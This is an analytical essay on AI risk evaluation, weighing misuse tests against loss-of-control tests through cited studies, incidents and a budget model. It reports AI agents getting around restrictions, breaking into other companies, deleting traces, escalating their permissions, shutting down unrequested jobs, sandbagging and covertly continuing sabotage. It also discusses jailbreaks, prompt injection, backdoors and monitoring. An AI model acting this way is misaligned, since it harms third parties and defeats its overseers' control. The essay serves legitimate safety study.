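Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a developer could, in principle, align a model in ways that don't increase the risk of misuse. One possibility is to train it to respect limits that apply to every user, since alignment doesn't have to mean obeying whoever is typing. Such a model would work reliably for the accountant and refuse the spies, provided it could recognize that they were posing as a security firm.

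Recent test results give the exception some support. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's jailbreak and honeypot tests, so resistance to misuse and good behaviour improved together. The evidence is mixed, because Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulations, and neither set of tests shows whether Astra would be more useful to a criminal who got past its refusals.

The main difficulty with open-weight models is that an attacker who downloads one could remove its refusals while keeping the honesty and reliability that alignment training gave it. Zhuo and colleagues point out that further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour at little cost. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent this, so the goals of preventing misuse and preventing loss of control conflict less for such models.

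A model that judges its users' aims and can refuse requests it considers harmful might also wrongly refuse a developer's attempt to correct it or shut it down. The developer can reduce this risk by training the model to decline harmful work but never to resist being stopped. A model can do both, since stopping doesn't require it to help anyone do harm.

The case for a conflict is strongest for training that only makes a model more obedient, and weak for training that also teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Such a conflict would still be no reason to prefer a misaligned model, which could do harm even when its user means well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung instead want developers to add robustness and control methods, and they consider good governance especially important. Robustness means a model keeps its intended behaviour when someone tries to trick it. Control methods aim to prevent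 harm even if a model is misaligned, for example by reviewing its actions or limiting its permissions. Many of these methods would also restrict a criminal directing the model.

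## Whether testing for one risk must wait for the other

Even when one safeguard works against both risks, evaluators have to decide what to test before a model's release, and in what order. Some would finish the misuse tests first. Others think testing for loss of control can't wait, and a few think neither has to wait for the other.

### The case for starting with misuse

Criminals and spies already use AI, and Anthropic has documented thefts from ministries, drone makers and about 200 customers of one software provider. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about people using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. On this view, evaluators who spend months on a hypothetical danger leave the victims of current misuse with less protection than they could have had.

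Misuse tests also have a stronger empirical basis. Evaluators can study real attackers, copy their methods and compare people who use a model with people who don't. Loss of control in the strict sense has never happened, so evaluators have no past cases to study.

Evaluators don't agree on what loss of control is. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, an overview of the group's policy work, describes a review of 130 works from academia, think tanks and government. Some of these works define loss of control to include failures that already happen, while others limit it to highly advanced or superintelligent AI. Apollo Research then set definitions aside and extracted 12 concrete scenarios from the literature. Until evaluators agree on such a list, two of them can both report testing for loss of control when they have tested for different things.

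Present-day misbehaviour by AI models is also hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. No one intended this, but it is unclear whether such outputs are a sign of anything worse to come. CSIS adds that no study has shown a deployed model to have a lasting aim incompatible with human safety, although models in staged tests have concealed their abilities and resisted correction. When a model writes a working attack on request, the result is much easier to interpret.

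The forum post *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* goes further, arguing that work on misuse would also solve loss of control. If developers could stop an advanced AI from doing harm when a cunning adversary orders it to, they could almost certainly stop it from doing harm that its user never intended. The post points to society's long experience of preventing people from hurting each other with firearms and other weapons.

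This argument has two weaknesses. Laws against violence work partly because people fear punishment, which may not deter a model. A model can also learn to refuse harmful requests without learning how to behave when the request is harmless. For example, OpenAI's agents began looking for ways around their restrictions while working on ordinary tasks such as spreadsheet work.

The post also disputes an estimate from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. The fund had estimated a 15% chance that loss of control would end humanity or drastically curtail its future if developers build artificial general intelligence by 2070. The post objects that this figure applies only if humanity survives earlier dangers. The correction is fair but usually small. If misuse had a 10% chance of destroying humanity first, the 15% would fall to 13.5%. The earlier danger may still deserve attention sooner.

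### The case against making loss of control wait

A company can replace stolen passwords, and the police may catch the thief. Loss of control in the strict sense has no practical remedy, and in the worst scenarios everyone dies. A small chance of losing control can therefore matter more than a much larger chance of misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that misuse has a 10% chance of killing a million people, and that loss of control has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion. The expected deaths are 100,000 from misuse and 8 million from loss of control.

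But the argument from severity depends on a probability that nobody can measure, and estimates vary widely. At a chance of 1 in 100,000, loss of control would account for 80,000 expected deaths, and misuse would rank first. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament's estimate of roughly 3% for the whole century. Neither figure separates loss of control from deliberate misuse. But even if loss of control made up only a tenth of the 3%, its probability would be 0.3%, three times the 1 in 1,000 in the example.

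A second reason not to wait is that preparation takes time and the risk may grow quickly. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect growth. More capable models are more likely to be seriously misaligned without anyone noticing, because more of their reasoning may be hidden. People will use them more heavily and give them more access. The models will also be better at gaining power or causing damage if they try.

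The post gives rough numbers for this, assuming the developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. AI that triples the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI taking over. The figure rises to about 5% for AI that speeds up research tenfold, and to 25% for AI that can only just automate it fully. These are one researcher's guesses, and the post calls them very uncertain. If they are even roughly right, the risk grows twentyfold between the first two levels, which could leave little time to develop tests once the danger is obvious. AISI needed five months just to build its hardest cyber range, and methods for finding hidden misalignment are far less developed than cyber ranges.

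Redwood Research concludes that efforts to prove that a model might be misaligned, so that its developer adopts burdensome precautions, should concentrate on very capable models that are already in heavy use. It argues that misalignment will probably become plausible well before most of the danger arrives, and that by the time the danger is large, the models will be so obviously powerful that decision-makers will be easier to convince. This is a good reason to postpone some of the persuading, but not the work on the methods, which have to be ready by then.

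Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same point about time for AI risk in general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued in September that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. But he included cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks, so his argument supports preparing for misuse as much as for loss of control.

The 2026 incidents made waiting harder to defend. Besides the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists Google's announcement that its Gemini models had unknowingly hacked three companies' systems in May. The incidents also changed some sceptics' minds. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company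 is still developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

They still disagree with much of the AI safety community. They consider the incidents primarily a security problem and reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They think society should instead identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and defend against each. They also think additional spending would do more good on controlling agents than on aligning them. But they want urgent measures against loss of control, so their disagreement is mainly about which measures to take.

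Kapoor and Narayanan find some comfort in the fact that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. If this continues, evaluators will get useful warnings before a disaster. It may not, since GPT-6 Astra could already underperform without being caught when OpenAI's researchers pushed it to. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argued in December that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with AI's capabilities.

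Finishing the misuse tests first is also risky in practice, because such a test can itself end in a break-in, as at Hugging Face in July. Evaluators need some idea of what such a model will do unprompted, and containment that holds if they are wrong, before they can safely measure what an attacker could do with it. Some loss-of-control work therefore has to come before the misuse tests, though not a complete programme.

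### One threat with two possible leaders

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. A person who misuses a tool is involved throughout, he argues, but as AI systems change from tools to agents, a person who misuses one mostly just tells it what to do. The agent then behaves much like a misaligned agent that adopted the same goal by itself. Ngo therefore doubts that how the agent got its goal is the best basis for classifying threats.

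The attacks of 2026 support his description, since the Russian-linked group's automated workflows and OpenAI's agents went through much the same stages.

Ngo also argues that people who try hard to prevent misuse end up doing much of the same technical work as people who try to prevent misalignment. The table gives four of his comparisons, and the last column adds a limit to each.

| Against misalignment | Against misuse | What they have in common | Where they differ |
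|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the model's behaviour | Monitoring users and their exchanges with the model | Much of the monitoring equipment | A misaligned model's user may have asked for nothing suspicious |
| Detecting a model that behaves well until it switches to another aim | Detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted | Finding rare inputs that radically change behaviour | Someone chose the backdoor's trigger, so investigators may be able to trace it |
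| Stopping AIs from passing hidden messages to each other | Stopping jailbreaks | Blocking inputs that lead a model to do something bad | People can usually read a jailbreak, but a hidden message may look harmless |
| Preventing an AI from seizing power | Preventing a few people from seizing power with AI | Limiting how much any one actor controls | Courts and elections can restrain people but not a model |

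The comparisons are most convincing for the equipment and the search methods. They are less convincing for the tests, because several tests measure the first step, which Ngo sets aside. A jailbreak test measures whether a model accepts a harmful order, and a honeypot measures whether it does harm without one, so a model can pass either test and fail the other.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* keeps misuse and misalignment apart as mechanisms while accepting that they can occur together. In misuse, the system may do exactly what its user wants. The paper represents what the user can then achieve as

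C(user with AI) = *f*(C(user), C(AI), *X*)

where C(user) is what the person can do unaided, C(AI) is the model's capability and *X* is the access available to the two together. The formula is schematic, and the paper doesn't assume that the AI always helps. But it shows why one measurement can't answer both questions. An evaluator who knows only C(AI) still has to find out who the users are and what they could do before. For a model acting alone, C(user) drops out and the model's own propensity matters instead.

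Combining the two problems could also hide conflicts between their solutions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that some alignment methods may make misuse more dangerous, and recommends that technical alignment papers briefly assess this side effect. It also recommends that safety assessments consider misuse by a model's designers and by people who steal it, not just by ordinary users. An evaluator who counted both kinds of outcome together as "misaligned" might not notice that a method reduced one danger but increased the other.

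Ngo's other argument, about governance, is that both risks depend more on who is involved than on whether a person or an AI is to blame. If terrorists are the main biological threat, openly released models look dangerous because terrorists can download them. If the main threat is a state's weapons programme, the state will have AI either way, and open models might help everyone else defend themselves. Misalignment varies just as much, since a misaligned model on one obscure server is a different problem from the same model in use throughout a major military.

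Ngo therefore proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of people and AIs that tries to gain power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations would count. Either the people or the AIs might be in charge, and it might not be clear which. He thinks most technical and policy work can go ahead without settling who is in charge, and that the coalition's size matters more. People who fear small groups worry about AI spreading too widely, while people who fear governments and large companies worry about too few actors controlling it. He wants a shared framework partly to keep the field from splitting into two camps over this disagreement.

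The idea is useful for planning defences, since a bank or a power company has to withstand an attack whoever leads it. It fits the 2026 incidents less well. OpenAI's agents were trying to get test answers and Anthropic's models acted carelessly, so neither group was obviously trying to gain power. How to stop an attack also depends on who leads it, since it could mean closing a spy's account or halting a company's own tests.

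### Negligence between accident and misuse

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, criticizes a related distinction for a different reason. He believes that most existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is "structural", like climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because they gain the benefits while everyone shares the danger. In his view, neither term fits a company that knowingly takes such a risk, because "accident" makes a painfully obvious result sound unforeseeable and "misuse" suggests that somebody wanted to destroy the world.

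Several commenters on the post disagreed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He added that "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it suggests that nobody in particular did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point but replied that the word "accident" leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when competition will keep pushing them to be less careful.

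Steven Byrnes, another researcher, defended the distinction, arguing that it matters whether an AI kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on or because they wanted it to. In his experience, newcomers tend to assume that any warning about AI and extinction is about the second case, however often he explains that he means the first. Krueger accepted that an influential early paper was probably right to use the distinction to show that misuse isn't the only danger. He mainly objects to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities.

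His complaint about blame is weaker when applied to the word "misalignment", which describes how a model behaves without assigning responsibility. His point about the missing middle is stronger. Nobody at OpenAI wanted an attack on Hugging Face, but staff had let a cyber test continue after an early warning.

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) describes a slower case that also needs both a person and an AI. Bob can buy an AI business strategist that will make his struggling company thrive. He buys it even though he suspects that, if everyone does the same, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years. The systems eventually devote all resources to keeping certain businesses nominally successful, and the future is worthless. The AI systems had the wrong aims, but people like Bob also knowingly chose the outcome.

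Neither kind of test would help much with Bob's AI. An uplift trial would show that it helps him run a lawful business. A honeypot might reveal nothing, because the AI has no need to deceive anyone while its customers keep giving it more influence. If Krueger and Grace are right about where most of the danger lies, evaluators who argue over misuse and loss of control are dividing money between two programmes that both miss it. Audits of how a company reacts to warnings would help with the negligence that Krueger describes. Bob's case is harder because no single company makes all the small decisions involved.

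### Two readings of Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, most of the discussion was about misuse. The model could find and exploit serious software flaws, so Anthropic limited access to selected defenders. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argued that policymakers should consider it in terms of loss of control. They asked what such a model will do when someone gives it a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits.

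Their evidence comes mostly from the system card, in which Anthropic described its tests of the model. They compare it with a list of warning signs from *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate threats. The table shows four of the behaviours, and the last column gives what each would mean for someone worried about misuse.

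| Behaviour | Warning sign of loss of control | Relevance to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| The model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests | Scheming and deception | Little, unless it also distorts tests of safeguards |
| Earlier versions tried to cover up actions and delete traces | Deception and self-preservation | High, because intruders want to stay hidden |
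| The model searched for passwords and increased its own permissions | Unauthorised acquisition of resources | High, because both are steps in a break-in |
| The model shut down more computing jobs than its user had asked | Pursuing a goal in an unintended way | Little, and it could even disrupt an attacker's plans |

Someone who looked only for misuse would give little attention to the first and last rows, which supports Verma and Tkeshelashvili's argument. The middle rows would alarm an evaluator looking for either risk.

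They also discuss how the system card could call the model both Anthropic's best-aligned so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage and people trust it with more. If a new model misbehaved half as often per task but people gave it ten times as many risky tasks, there would still be five times as many incidents.

Several facts weigh against their reading. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic described the final model as greatly improved, though not free of reckless or deceptive behaviour. It rated the risk of significant harm from misaligned actions as very low, but higher than for previous models. In AISI's tests, the model did not begin sabotage spontaneously. When AISI started it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued twice as often as its predecessors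 and usually tried to hide this. That result is stronger evidence of how the model acts once sabotage is under way than of what it would do unprompted.

However, a bad start could come from an attacker. Verma and Tkeshelashvili warn that a criminal could plant instructions in material the model reads, and that the model might then continue the sabotage covertly. An ordinary user could trigger the same behaviour by mistake. Here a misaligned tendency makes misuse easier, so an evaluator who studied only one risk would underestimate both.

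Their case grew stronger in July, when a successor, Mythos 5, tried to attack a stranger's software project during AISI's test. The evidence therefore supports treating Mythos as a loss-of-control problem as well as a misuse problem. Verma and Tkeshelashvili emphasise loss of control, but they object only to looking at the model "solely" through misuse.

Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of the model as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that developers should keep testing models before deployment but put more weight on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether a model may keep its access. If they are right, it makes little sense to finish all testing for one risk before starting on the other, because some evidence about loss of control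 will appear only while people are using the model.

### What experts would give priority

Two large groups of experts have considered priorities, and neither told evaluators to address only one of the risks. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came out of a May meeting of more than 100 participants, sets out research priorities for both without ranking the two risks. The priorities it lists as most critical include preventing and withstanding the growing number of misuse incidents, making open-weight models safer, and developing tests and controls for models that resist oversight.

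It notes that the two fields are at different stages. It calls for harder cyber tests that keep pace with the strongest models, and for loss-of-control tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. It describes assessing loss of control as more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. But several of its priorities serve both fields, such as agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities for outside testers and shared reporting of incidents. The meeting took place two months before the July incidents, so the participants made these judgements about loss of control without having seen the strongest evidence for it.

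The 272 experts in Saeri and colleagues' study estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years if current practices continue. They put it at 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost entirely. Some scenarios fall into both categories, so adding the two figures would count those scenarios twice.

The experts also estimated the risks if governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell by 9 percentage points to 12%. The estimate for misalignment fell by 8 points to 9%, which implies about 17% without those efforts. Both estimates therefore fell by a little less than half. When each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other category. Misalignment was not among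 the five most common choices.

These answers lean only moderately towards misuse. A catastrophe in the study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a very expensive cyberattack counts the same as human extinction. The case for focusing on loss of control rests largely on outcomes far beyond that threshold, which the percentages don't measure separately. The experts also answered in late 2025, before models broke into other companies, and they may have had different measures in mind for "pragmatic" efforts.

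A test is worth its cost if the result could change a decision, so the size of a risk doesn't determine how much to spend on testing for it. If a developer will apply strict cyber filters whatever an uplift trial shows, another trial adds little, even when misuse is the larger risk.

### Sharing a budget of 100

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the overlap saves. An evaluator has a budget of 100 for each model. Testing a shared capability, such as hacking, costs 40. Work specific to misuse, such as uplift trials and jailbreak tests, costs 30, and work specific to loss of control costs 60.

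The specific work differs for the two risks because misuse depends on a model's safeguards, while loss of control depends on its training, how well developers can examine its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The table compares four plans for a model that has the capability.

| Plan | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
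| Two separate programmes, each with its own capability test | 170 | Nothing |
| One joint programme | 130 | Nothing |
| Capability test and loss-of-control work | 100 | The misuse work |
| Capability test and misuse work | 70 | The loss-of-control work, though the remaining 30 would pay for half of it |

Sharing the capability test saves 40, almost a quarter of the cost of separate programmes. The joint programme still costs 30 more than the evaluator has, so the evaluator must leave some testing out, though less than if the programmes were separate.

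The calculation changes if the shared test shows that the model lacks the capability. A model that can't hack can neither help a criminal do it nor do it on its own initiative, so the 40 settles both questions for that capability. Let *q* be the probability that the capability is absent. Every model needs the shared test, and a share 1 − *q* of them also needs the other 90 of specific work. The average cost per model is

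40 + 90(1 − *q*)

The average cost is no more than 100 only if *q* is at least one third. If nine in ten models lack the capability, the average cost is 49, and there is plenty of money to test for both risks. If half of them lack it, the cost is 85. If only one in ten lacks it, the cost is 121, and the evaluator has to leave something out.

As models become more capable, *q* falls and the choice becomes more real. For cyber offense in the strongest models, *q* is already close to zero. Critics who called the choice false in 2023 or 2024 had a better case than they would today, because many models then failed the capability tests, and a failure could settle both questions.

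The threshold of one third depends on three assumptions. One is that the evaluator can pool money across many models. A model without the capability leaves 60 unspent, which covers the shortfall of 30 on each of two capable models. Without pooling, the tests for each capable model would exceed its budget. Pooling also needs a reasonably large number of models. With ten independent models and a *q* of one half, the combined budget of 1,000 covers full tests of up to six capable models, so the evaluator would stay within budget about 83% of the time.

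The example also assumes that no model sandbags. If a model hides its skill, the evaluator stops after spending 40 and wrongly considers both questions settled. Checks for sandbagging cost money too. The example further assumes that the shared test covers the thresholds for both risks. A test of unaided performance could rule out an attack by the model itself without ruling out misuse. The next table shows how relaxing these two assumptions raises the minimum *q*.

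| Assumptions | Cost if the capability is absent | Cost if it is present | Minimum *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 40 | 130 | 33% |
| Checks for sandbagging add 15 to the shared test | 55 | 145 | 50% |
| A finding of absence doesn't settle misuse, so that work is still necessary | 70 | 130 | 50% |
| Both changes | 85 | 145 | 75% |

With both changes, three-quarters of models would have to lack the capability for the budget to be enough.

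If a model is so capable that everyone already knows it can hack, an evaluator could skip the shared test, which takes 40, and do both kinds of specific work for 90, within the budget. This could work for a minor update to a recently tested model. It is riskier for a new model, because the specific work depends on knowing what the model can do. Evaluators can't choose suitable honeypots, or decide which requests a filter must block, if they know only that the model is good at hacking.

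If the budget can't cover both, the developer's plans for the model are a better guide to what to cut than a general ranking of the two risks. If the developer is about to publish the weights, misuse work is hard to postpone, because nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. If the developer will start by letting the model run code across its own servers, with few outside users, the loss-of-control work should come first. A developer that plans to do both at once needs the full 130.
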